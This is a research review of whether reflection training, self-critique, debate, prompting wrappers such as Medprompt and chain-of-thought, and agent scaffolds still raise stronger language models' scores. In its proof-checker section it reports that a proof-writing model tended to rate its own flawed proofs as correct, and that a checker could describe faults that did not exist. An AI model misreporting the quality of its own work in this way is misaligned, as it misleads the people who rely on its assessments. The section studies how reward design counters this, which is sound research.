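Training on text with more reflection improved models, but mainly by improving their first answers. Kang and colleagues took the same kind of worked solutions, cut them off after one to six appearances of the right answer, and trained two small models on them, using the same number of tokens each time. The longest version beat the shortest by 4.05 points, of which 3.75 came from better first answers. Increasing the share of examples in which a reflection corrected a mistake made no clear difference. Reinforcement learning improved a 7-billion-parameter model's first answers by 7.7 points, but increased the gain from later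 reflection by only 0.1 points.

### The same error under another name

Tsui tested whether models miss errors because they lack the knowledge to correct them, or because the errors appear in their own text. In one example, the statement that 1 + 1 = 3 appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. The two versions are otherwise identical. The blind spot is the share of the model's success on the user's errors that disappears when the errors are its own:

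blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on errors in its own reply ÷ accuracy on errors in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models without reasoning training. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better on errors in their own replies. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections cut its blind spot by 76 per cent.

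Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent, without any training. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 56.7 to 90.2 per cent, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's 90.8. On this test, a one-word prompt therefore had much the same effect as long training. But every reply in the test contained an error, so "Wait" could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. In ordinary use, it might raise the break rate as well as the fix rate.

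The models had not made these errors themselves, which matters because Kumar and colleagues found that imitation can teach a model to correct a fixed set of answers without helping it correct its own. Tsui also showed models errors that they had made and left uncorrected. Putting these errors in a user's message, so that they appeared to be someone else's, helped, but the models still caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them.

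### Training on critiques that lead to the right answer

Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Critic-CoT*, trained Llama 3 70B to judge a solution one step at a time. They used the known answers to choose which critiques to train on, and used no reinforcement learning reward. They kept a critique of a wrong solution only if it identified a faulty step and led to a revision with the right answer, and a critique of a right solution only if it found no fault. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the first set of critiques, and the trained model then critiqued its own solutions to produce more.

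Training raised the accuracy of the model's first answers on MATH-500 from 50.4 to 57.6 per cent, and revising them added only 0.2 points. On GSM8K, first answers rose from 89.6 to 91.7 per cent, and revision brought them to 93.3, removing 19 per cent of the remaining errors. Training the model on GPT-4 Turbo's solutions instead gave 48.0 per cent on MATH-500, so copying a stronger model's solutions does not explain the gain.

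The trained critic was more useful for filtering answers before a vote. A vote over 96 answers scored 64.6 per cent on MATH-500, and discarding those in which the critic found a fault raised this to 66.6. The filtered vote took 192 calls, one to write each answer and one to check it. A plain vote over 512 answers scored 65.4 per cent. The filtered vote solved only six more problems than this, but the result suggests that the critic improved accuracy in a way that adding more votes did not.

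### A trained checker for proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to check proofs written in ordinary language, which no program can verify. Mathematicians first scored proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and the checker then earned a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs. But a checker could give a flawed proof the right score while describing faults that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported faults were real, and multiplied the first checker's reward by the second's score.

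The model that wrote the proofs had a similar weakness. When it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. Its new reward was:

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its self-assessment × quality of its self-assessment

If the model's assessment of its own proof is well argued, a correct proof that it rates as correct receives a reward of 1. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the model rates it as worthless and 0 if the model rates it as perfect. Training therefore rewards honesty about a failure, but much less than it rewards a correct proof.

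The final model both wrote and checked proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as many as Huang and Yang's pipeline solved with prompts alone. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before the first revision. Shao and colleagues did not compare it with a model that used the same computation without the self-assessment training, so we can't tell from the contest scores how much that training contributed.

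When a proof writer improves, its errors become harder to find, as Song and colleagues saw in other tasks. To help the checker keep up, the researchers ran many checks on each new proof, confirmed the faults those checks reported, and trained the checker on the results. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely.

### Training for debate and disagreement

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to use answers from other copies of themselves. In their method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, the model answers a problem several times, then reads two of those solutions and answers again. In the best version, the two solutions end in the most common and second most common answers. The model receives a reward of +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one, both before and after it reads the solutions.

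The study compared self-debate training with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. After ordinary training, five copies of Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 54.2 per cent on four mathematics benchmarks with a vote and 53.6 after a round of debate. After self-debate training, they scored 56.7 with the vote and 61.6 after debate. In Choi and colleagues' theory, debate adds nothing on average, but this training could change that because it rewards copies for telling good reasons from bad. However, the debate took ten calls and the vote only five, and the study did not include a vote over ten. With 32 samples per question, a vote by the same trained model beat the debate on all three of the harder benchmarks.

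A model also needs to reject criticism that is wrong. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained models to do this with a method called Self-Disagreement. The model answers a question, then argues against its answer in a separate call, even if the answer seems right. In a third call, it rules on the objection and gives a final answer. It earns 1 point for a right first answer, usually 1 for a right final answer, and 0.4 for a correct ruling. It loses 0.5 for giving up a right answer, and 0.5 for ending with a wrong answer after a valid objection. The objection earns nothing, so the model has no incentive to make it weak.

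The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on nine benchmarks after an objection. In the last column, every version started from the same first answers and received the same objections from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Method | After its own objection | After Gemini's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 50.0% | 52.3% |
| Prompt to review the answer | 50.1% | 52.7% |
| Reinforcement learning for accuracy alone | 50.1% | 51.4% |
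| Vote over 64 samples | 52.2% | 50.2% |
| SCoRe | 53.2% | 51.6% |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.9% | 66.4% |

Every answer faced an objection, so these are not ordinary benchmark scores. In a separate test with 17 challengers, training raised the share of right answers that Qwen kept against a wrong objection from 53.3 to 88.9 per cent. But when the challenger was right and Qwen was wrong, the share of answers that Qwen corrected fell from 84.1 to 53.3 per cent. At these rates, training helps only if wrong objections to right answers are more than about 0.87 times as common as right objections to wrong answers. This is likely when a challenger disputes every answer, but the same training could do harm if the objections come from a reliable test suite.

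### What can another check still add?

If a model already re-checks its work, a prompt that says "check your work" mostly tells it to do what it already does. The most direct evidence is that unguided revision barely changed scores in RefineBench, even for reasoning models. A possible explanation is that further reflection usually repeats the answer, as it did in Kang and colleagues' tests. None of this isolates the effect of training, which would require giving the same prompt to a model before and after it learned to check itself. Comparing model generations is a rougher substitute. The review prompt that Abbasloo and Cheng tested added only 0.1 points, but Qwen3-8B was probably running without long reasoning in their experiment, since it scored 17.5 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 70.8 per cent in Kang and colleagues' tests.

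SCoRe is an exception because it trains the model to revise well when asked, so removing the request would remove the gain. Training therefore makes a prompt redundant if the model learns to check its work unprompted, but not if it learns to rely on a second call to revise it.

A separate call may help because it can avoid the assumptions in the first working. Shao and colleagues found that a separate checker caught flaws the proof's writer had passed over, but they had trained the checker on expert scores, so separation alone may not explain its success. Tsui tested models on their own errors but changed only who seemed to have made them, so the models still read the faulty text. Hiding the draft did improve Chain-of-Verification's results, but with a model from 2023. The evidence still lacks a comparison, on a current reasoning model, between a checker that cannot see the first working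 and a fresh attempt with the same number of tokens. This comparison is needed because a call that starts again from the question may help only by adding another vote.

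## Do question-answering wrappers lose value on stronger models?

Question-answering wrappers are scaffolds that only rearrange prompts and calls, without giving the model any tools. They are a simple way to test whether better training makes such help redundant. Their gains have often shrunk when researchers used them with newer models, though not always because the method had stopped working.

### Medprompt and o1-preview

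In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) present Medprompt, a four-step wrapper they built for GPT-4. They tested it on MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4 per cent with five fixed examples in the prompt and 90.2 per cent with Medprompt, which removed 47 per cent of the errors without any training.

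1. **Prepare examples.** GPT-4 writes out its working for a set of training questions, and the program keeps the solutions that reach the official answer.
2. **Find similar questions.** For each new question, the program puts the five most similar solved examples in the prompt.
3. **Answer five times.** Each call shows the answer options in a different order, because GPT-4 tended to favour certain positions.
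4. **Vote.** The program returns the most common answer.

The written working added 3.4 points, and the examples and the shuffled vote each added 2.2, although these figures depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts. The researchers also set aside a fifth of each benchmark until the end. Medprompt did slightly better on those questions than on the rest (91.3 against 90.6 per cent on average), so they had not tuned the method to particular questions.

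OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) gave it the MedQA questions with no examples and no vote. It scored 96.0 per cent, making about 51 errors, compared with about 125 for GPT-4 with Medprompt. Plain o1-preview also scored higher on seven of the eight other medical benchmarks in the comparison. One was Japan's 2024 medical licensing exam, which was held after o1-preview's training cutoff, so the model can't have relied on memorised answers. It scored 98.2 per cent, against 92.7 for GPT-4 with Medprompt.

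These scores show that a better model beat an older model in a wrapper, but not whether the wrapper could still help the better model. Nori and colleagues tested Medprompt's components on o1-preview one at a time. Adding five examples to the prompt lowered its MedQA score, and examples slightly hurt performance on average across the benchmarks. o1-preview already wrote out its reasoning when answering, and OpenAI advised against asking for it. Voting over shuffled options still raised accuracy on every benchmark.

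The vote was expensive, however. Running all of MedQA cost about $5 with GPT-4o and a few examples in the prompt (88 per cent correct), $50 with GPT-4o and Medprompt (92 per cent), and $500 with a vote over five answers from o1-preview (96 per cent). Some MedQA questions have wrong official answers or missing information, so o1-preview may already have been close to the highest possible score.

### Asking a model to think step by step

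*To CoT or not to CoT?* reviewed over 100 papers, tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that chain-of-thought prompts gave large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gain in mathematics still holds, using GSM8K and three small models from 2024. The last two columns compare adding "Let's think step by step" with giving the problem alone.

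| Model | Best score with worked examples from the dataset | Problem alone | With "step by step" | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 67.3% | 81.4% | 14.1 | 43% |
| Mathstral 7B | 74.2% | 83.8% | 86.1% | 2.3 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.6% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 2.3 | 20% |

Mathstral and Qwen made fewer errors than Llama without the phrase, and adding it removed a smaller share of those errors. Mathstral writes out its working even when given only the problem. Llama sometimes answers first and reasons afterwards. In one problem about mixing two fruit drinks, it began with "16 liters", briefly reached the correct 15, and then reasoned its way back to 16. The phrase prevents this kind of mistake, which Mathstral seldom makes even without it.

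Worked examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues suggest this happened because the model had to imitate the short style of the dataset's solutions. When Mathstral wrote the examples itself, it scored 83.6 per cent, about the same as with no examples. GPT-4 had also done better on MedQA with its own explanations than with expert-written ones (86.9 against 83.8 per cent). *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also found that examples no longer improve strong models' reasoning and mainly show them the expected format.

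If a prompt lowers a model's score, using it as the baseline also exaggerates the gains from new methods. Mathstral's developers reported 77.1 per cent on GSM8K using worked examples, but the model scores 83.8 without any method. A new method that scored 84 would appear to add about seven points, although the gain over the model alone would be 0.2.

Studies of newer models disagree partly because they use different baselines. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) lists the baselines that earlier studies compared with chain-of-thought prompting. Some gave the model only the question and let it reply freely, while others told it to give only the answer. A model that reasons by habit will do so in a free reply, so the chain-of-thought prompt adds little, but the same prompt can look valuable if the baseline rules out reasoning. *ReasonLab* (2026)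 used the second kind of baseline, comparing prompting techniques with direct answers to multiple-choice questions. Five techniques gained between 3.9 and 4.7 points, and none clearly beat the others, though they ranged from a short clause giving the model a role to a scaffold that first wrote three worked examples. The two techniques that did not ask for reasoning gained nothing. The elaborate techniques apparently helped only by getting the model to reason before it answered.

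Some strong models still benefit from chain-of-thought prompts. *THEMIS* (2026) tested fraud detection in scientific figures and found that the prompts helped both GPT-5 and the weaker Llama 4 Maverick, though they helped Llama more. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning about general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Among models that scored above 75 per cent without the prompt, adding it reduced accuracy by an average of 11 per cent, though the losses varied widely. Selecting models for their high scores without the prompt exaggerates the drop, because some of them will have scored well by luck.

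### A prompt that stopped helping

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, describes a "Prompting Inversion", in which a prompt that helped one model held back its successor. The prompt, called Sculpting, tells the model that it is a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and must use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, not common sense. Khan compared Sculpting on GSM8K with an ordinary step-by-step prompt and with the question alone, running each once.

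| Model | Problems | Bare question | Step by step | Sculpting | Errors removed, step by step | Errors removed, Sculpting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 36% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% | 42% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% | 39% | 0% |

The rules may have stopped GPT-4o from adding its own assumptions. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests won't come. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o reduced the number twice, once for the guests and once for the bags. GPT-5 applied the same rules too literally. In a problem where one phone is "two times older" than a one-year-old phone, it calculated the phone's age as three years instead of two.

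The evidence for an inversion is uneven. On GPT-4o, Sculpting beats the step-by-step prompt by four problems out of 100, which could easily be chance. One of the cases that Khan credits to Sculpting asks for the next term in the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and gives the official answer as 18. The step-by-step answer, 17, continues the printed numbers correctly but counts as an error. The GPT-5 result is firmer, because 31 problems separate the two prompts. But Sculpting scored the same as the bare question on GPT-5, so it stopped helping but did no overall harm. Khan also labels the model "gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01", which is odd because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and this leaves some doubt about which model Khan tested.

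In Khan's table, the step-by-step prompt gained five points on both GPT-4o models and only 2.4 on GPT-5, but it removed about two fifths of the errors on all three models. The paper does not stress this result. Some of the gain may come from how replies were scored. When a reply did not mark its final answer, the scoring program took the last number in it, so "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" would count as 40. Unlike the bare question, the step-by-step prompt included an instruction to state the final answer clearly.

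### Multi-agent methods on a newer model

In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared results from earlier papers, which they attribute to ChatGPT, with their own tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash. MetaGPT and self-collaboration split a programming task among model calls with different roles, such as analyst and coder. The error reductions below are calculated from the scores.

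| Method and benchmark | ChatGPT: one call → several | Errors removed | Gemini 2.0 Flash: one call → several | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, HumanEval | 67.0% → 87.7% | 63% | 90.2% → 93.2% | 31% |
| Self-collaboration, MBPP | 52.2% → 68.2% | 33% | 79.6% → 80.8% | 6% |
| Debate, GSM8K | 77% → 85% | 35% | 93.8% → 94.6% | 13% |

All three gains shrank by both measures, so limited room for improvement cannot fully explain the decline. But the comparisons differed in more than the model. Gao and colleagues could not reproduce the original self-collaboration results, so they rewrote the method's prompts and removed the tester. The earlier debate score came from only 100 problems. In another of Gao and colleagues' GSM8K comparisons, debate scored 93.6 per cent and a single call scored 94.0, so debate's small lead with Gemini may be noise.

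They also compared neighbouring models problem by problem. When they replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash, both approaches solved more problems, but the number solved only by the multi-agent method and the number solved only by the single call each stayed about the same. The gap between the methods is the difference between those two numbers, so the multi-agent advantage did not clearly decline over this smaller step.

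Harder tests gave mixed results. On AIME competition problems, debate raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 25.0 to 38.3 per cent. Debate used about 20 times as many tokens as a single call, and Gao and colleagues did not test a vote using the same number of tokens, so the extra attempts may explain the gain. Self-collaboration had even more room to improve accuracy on BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, but raised it only from 22.3 to 23.0 per cent. On the ordinary BigCodeBench, accuracy fell from 47.4 to 46.0 per cent.

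### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

A wrapper might also help less because the remaining errors are harder to fix. Li calls this the error depth hypothesis and bases it on an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the most accurate of three models fixed the smallest share of its errors. However, the margins of error overlap because the samples are small. In one attempt, DeepSeek-Chat fixed 5 of 30 errors and GPT-3.5 fixed 45 of 168.

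Faulty questions could account for much of the difference. Up to ten of the 500 problems Li used may be faulty, based on Cobbe and colleagues' estimate for GSM8K. If each model's errors included ten such problems, DeepSeek-Chat would have repaired 5 of its 20 real errors (25 per cent) and GPT-3.5 would have repaired 45 of its 158 (28 per cent).

The gap over three rounds, 20 against 68 per cent, is too large for that explanation. But the program retried only answers known to be wrong and counted the best result from any round. This favours a model whose answers vary more between attempts, even if it never identifies its mistakes. When asked whether its solutions were correct, Claude 3 Haiku identified only 15 of its 148 errors, yet it repaired 43 in one attempt, so many repairs probably came from solving the problem again.

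Li's direct evidence about depth is a breakdown of errors by type. Calculation slips made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 per cent of DeepSeek-Chat's. Most of DeepSeek-Chat's errors were faults of logic or interpretation. But each model labelled its own errors, and nobody checked the labels. DeepSeek-Chat's percentages (44, 33 and 22) also don't match any split of its 30 errors, though they would match a split of as few as nine.

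The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the stronger model's errors were more persistent on these problems. The experiment by Song and colleagues, described earlier, better supports the general idea. Li's three models were also all old by January 2026, and none was a reasoning model.

The stronger model also has more right answers that revision could make wrong. At the rates Li measured for one attempt, revising every answer would raise DeepSeek-Chat's accuracy only if fewer than about 1 per cent of its right answers became wrong. GPT-3.5's accuracy would rise even if up to 13 per cent of its right answers became wrong. Li did not measure how many right answers revision would make wrong.

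### Scaffolds written by stronger models

A well-designed scaffold can still raise scores more than switching to a better model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds to help a weaker one answer four sets of theory-of-mind questions, which ask what a character believes or wants. Each strong model saw 195 sample questions and revised its scaffold before the researchers tested the scaffold on 3,900 questions. The weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 48.8 per cent by itself and 91.2 per cent with the best scaffold. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9 per cent by itself, but the researchers didn't test it with a scaffold, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would have gained.

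The researchers tested a second, stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table averages results across the scaffolds that the same five builders wrote for each model.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini alone | With scaffold | Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% | 89% | 49% | 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% | 73% | 82% | 77% |
| MMToM-QA | 41% | 70% | 75% | 84% |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% | 71% | 98% | 96% |
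| Average | 48.8% | 75.0% | 76.1% | 87.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini gained 26 points on average and Gemini gained 11, but the scaffolds removed similar shares of their errors (51 and 46 per cent). Almost all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM, the one benchmark where it started as low as GPT-5.4-mini. Scaffolds often hurt Gemini's performance where it was already strong. They lowered its score in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, but never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's.

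These scaffolds often replaced the target model's reasoning with code. BigToM's questions depend on whether a character saw something change, which a short program can often check. On average, code answered about 94 per cent of BigToM questions without the model's reasoning. One scaffold used code or fixed rules to answer every question on all four benchmarks and scored 87.9 per cent. Such a score measures the builder's program, so it is weak evidence of how well a wrapper helps the model inside it.

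Only 7 of the 57 scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini used self-critique, in the form of a verification pass, and they averaged 67.9 per cent, compared with 77.5 for the rest. This does not show that verification caused the lower scores, because the builders that chose it may have been the weaker ones. A scaffold designed by people brought the two models almost level, at 93.9 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and 94.1 for Gemini.

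### Four explanations for a shrinking gain

The cases above fit four different explanations, which lead to different expectations for a harder test.

| Explanation | On the original test | On a harder test |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark is near its ceiling | The gain in points shrinks, but the share of errors removed holds up | The gain in points returns |
| Training has absorbed the habit | Both measures shrink | The gain stays small, unless the problems need more of the habit than the model supplies unprompted |
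| The remaining errors are harder | Both measures shrink | Some gain returns if the problems are longer and cause more slips, but little if they need ideas the model lacks |
| The prompt was fitted to an older model's faults | Both measures shrink, and the prompt may do harm | The gain stays lost until someone rewrites the prompt |

The ceiling on scores explains more of the decline in gains than reports usually acknowledge. It fits the results for the step-by-step prompt on GPT-5 and the theory-of-mind scaffolds, where the share of errors removed barely fell. It also fits the BBEH result, where revision removed similar shares of Mistral Large's and Gemini 3 Pro's errors, though their gains in points were very different. It can't explain why programming roles added almost nothing on BigCodeBench-Hard, where three quarters of the answers were wrong.

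The best explanation for why Mathstral gained so little from a request to think step by step is that it had already absorbed the habit. If so, the old gain should return when the prompt is compared with answers given without any working, which would not happen if the remaining errors were simply harder to fix. *QuantumBench* (2025) suggests that difficulty alone will not restore the gain. It tested ten models without reasoning training on hard questions about quantum science, and a step-by-step prompt generally helped them only a little. This result also fits the third explanation, because more working can't supply knowledge that a model lacks.

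To test whether errors have become harder to repair, researchers could give an older and a newer model the same set of wrong solutions, including some by each model. If both repair the older model's mistakes more often than the newer one's, the errors have become harder. To test whether a prompt has gone out of date, they could rewrite it for the new model. Sculpting is the clearest candidate for a rewrite, since GPT-5 did better once it was free to use common sense. Mathstral is a similar case, because it had trouble with the dataset's examples but examples in its own style did no harm.

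The last three problems should affect voting less, because voting doesn't teach the model a habit, require it to recognise its errors or depend much on the wording of a prompt. On a harder test, voting should regain value on questions where a strong model's answers vary but the right one is still the most common.

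## Do agent scaffolds with planning and review lose value on stronger models?

An agent scaffold gives a model tools, keeps notes or shortens the history when a long job fills the model's input, and applies a rule for when to stop. Many scaffolds also require a written plan and add a second call to review the work. Weaker models often need this help. On the strongest models, fixed instructions now tend to raise the cost of a run without improving accuracy, but a check that brings in new information can still help on tasks the model can't do reliably alone.

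### What a change in score can show

The choice of scaffold can make a large difference to a model's success rate and cost. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 60.3 per cent of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 with one scaffold, at $4.66 per task. With another, it solved 52.4 per cent at $19.94 per task.

A result like this is weak evidence about planning or review, because whole scaffolds differ in many ways. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares scaffolds for small models. One combines the model's own decision to stop with automatic checks, while another leaves the decision to the model alone. The two also have different prompts and tools, so any of these differences could explain a gap between their scores. An agent without a reviewer also still gets some outside feedback, such as the error message when it runs a faulty program.

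The choice of scaffold can also matter more for a stronger model, even when a minimal scaffold works best. On the research tasks in *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 scored between 56.1 and 58.1 per cent with every scaffold. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62.2 per cent with Claude Code, 64.6 with Hermes Agent and 68.3 with mini-SWE-agent, which is deliberately minimal.

### Giving the model fewer instructions

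The broadest evidence for simpler scaffolds comes from a test in December 2026. *Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that gives the model a command line, a memory it can edit and a meter that tracks its spending. The model decides how to approach the task, how long a command may run and what to remember. *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Freehand uses about 350 tokens of fixed instructions and one tool, while OpenAI's Codex starts with about 15,100 tokens and 23 tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code with about 8,500 tokens and 22 tools.

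Zeng and colleagues tested frontier models from three families in five domains, for 11 settings in all. Freehand scored higher than the model developer's own scaffold in every setting, by 5.1 points on average, and cost 49 per cent less. With lower-tier models, the developers' scaffolds scored higher. The researchers say fixed instructions help weaker models but restrict frontier ones.

Freehand also beat a scaffold that had only a command line but still imposed a fixed workflow and fixed time limits, so a shorter list of tools does not explain the whole gain. The experiment does not show that planning and checking are useless to a frontier model, because a model in Freehand can still plan its work and test the result, or skip either step when the task doesn't need it.

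A small follow-up, *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026), shows how a fixed rule can do harm. It reports 64 jobs run on Opus 5.5 and on Haiku 5.5, the successor to Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the two scaffolds required the model to explore, plan, implement and verify, and stopped any command after 20 seconds. One task included a build that took 35 seconds. The models passed this task in one of four tries under the fixed limit, and in all four when they could choose their own limit. Those three failures were the only ones in the experiment.

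The models passed all of the other seven tasks with both scaffolds, so the required plan and verification added cost without changing any results. These tasks were too easy to show whether planning or verification improves accuracy. That may also be why the weaker model, Haiku, did not do better with the more prescriptive scaffold, although the Freehand results suggest it would.

In other tests, elaborate scaffolds added little on average. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), a bare scaffold was about as accurate on 100 tasks as Claude Code and Codex, which often cost twice as much. In *MultiVerse* (2026), scaffolds built for everyday users scored 0.05 points lower on average than a bare one, though some combinations of model and scaffold showed large gains or losses. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol needed information that only the user had. It asked the user when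 run with the bare scaffold, but made more than 150 tool calls looking for the information when run inside a scaffold called OpenClaw.

Chance explains much of the variation on individual tasks. In *MultiVerse*, switching from the bare scaffold to another changed the outcome in 24.7 per cent of comparisons, but repeating a task with the same scaffold changed it in 21.7 per cent. Studies that run each task only once are therefore weak evidence. In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which ran each task once, replacing Codex with mini-SWE-agent raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score on four engineering tasks and lowered it on eleven.

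### Comparing weaker and stronger models

*Beyond the Model* (2026) compared the same two scaffolds on a weaker and a stronger model, using SWE-bench Verified. The more elaborate SWE-agent scored 9.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 4.1 points higher with Claude 4 Sonnet. As a share of the tasks mini-SWE-agent failed, the lead fell from about 20 to 12 per cent, so the stronger model's smaller room for improvement does not fully explain the decline.

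The pattern was different for DeepSeek's models. The OpenCode scaffold added little with DeepSeek-R1, more with V3 and V3.1, and almost nothing with V4-Pro, which scored 34.3 per cent with OpenCode and 33.7 with mini-SWE-agent. Perhaps the weakest model could not use the extra features and the strongest did not need them. V4-Pro still had much room to improve, since it failed about two thirds of the tasks.

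*EverydayBench* (2026) compared scaffolds on 77 everyday digital tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex passed 32.5 per cent and Qwen Code 13.0, a difference of 15 tasks. With the stronger GPT-6 Sol, Codex passed 39.0 per cent and Qwen Code 32.5, a difference of five.

Weak models may benefit most from scaffolds designed for a particular job. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an agent study small models' failures on seven business tasks and adjust the instructions, tools and control loops. The new scaffolds significantly improved performance in 16 of 21 combinations of task and model. The best small-model agent reached 89.7 per cent of a large model's performance at 4 per cent of the cost.

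Adding agents does not reliably help either. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs, using the same tools, prompts and compute. Across 260 configurations, stronger models did better on average under all five designs, but coordination that did not suit the task lowered performance.

### Testing planning, tools and memory separately

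In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one part of a scaffold at a time. They tested three sizes of the open model Nemotron-3 and a model from another family, Mistral-Medium-3.5. With planning on, the model wrote a plan before acting and updated it as it worked, and the scaffold included the latest plan in every call to the model. Each cell below gives the result without planning, then with it.

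| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Cost per task | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0% → 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1% → 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3% → 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

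Planning nearly doubled the smallest model's score on SWE-bench Verified, the only significant change in accuracy in the table. It made no clear difference to the larger models' accuracy, although they still failed at least three in ten tasks. For the two strongest models, planning mainly lowered the cost.

Records of the runs suggest why. The smallest model ended 68.6 per cent of its SWE-bench runs before changing any code when it had no plan, and 27.8 per cent when it had one. The largest Nemotron model nearly always edited the code even without a plan. For that model and Mistral, planning cut turns on SWE-bench by about a quarter, mostly by removing checks made after the edit. Accuracy hardly changed, so most of those checks were probably redundant. This is only indirect evidence about self-critique, because Fan and colleagues did not test a separate review step.

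They also replaced the scaffold's special tools for reading, searching and editing files with a plain command line. On SWE-bench, this lowered the smallest model's score from 25.2 to 10.2 per cent. On Terminal-Bench, two thirds of that model's runs ended after it called tools that had been removed. The largest Nemotron model's SWE-bench score rose from 65.8 to 69.4 per cent, and its cost fell by about half. But a model's strength does not determine which tools it needs. Mistral was about as accurate as the largest Nemotron model on SWE-bench with the full set of tools, yet its score fell from 68.6 to 45.4 per cent without them.

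The pattern was different for memory management, which helped the largest Nemotron model more than the smallest at every input limit tested on SWE-bench, though results on Terminal-Bench were less regular. The scaffold can remove old tool results and summarise earlier work so that a long run fits within the model's input limit. On SWE-bench with a limit of 32,000 tokens, this raised the smallest model's score from 9.4 to 21.2 per cent and the largest model's from 6.4 to 55.6 per cent. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, the smallest model gained 0.4 points and the largest gained 6.0. A stronger model can make better use of a long run, so it loses more when the run ends early.

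### When a stronger model gained more

The main evidence that elaborate scaffolds keep their value comes from Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Before collecting the data, Starace registered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The experiment used three scaffolds:

- **ReAct.** The model alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop.
- **Planner-actor-rater.** One role divides up the task, another carries out each part, and a third reviews progress and either accepts the work or asks for a revision.
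- **Planner-then-executor.** The model writes a plan without using tools, and a fresh call carries it out. There is no separate reviewer.

Five models tried 53 questions from GAIA's Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, up to three times each. The table leaves out runs affected by a software fault.

| Model | Best minus worst scaffold, Level 1 | Best minus worst scaffold, Level 2 | Planner-actor-rater minus ReAct, Level 2 |
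|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points | 19 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

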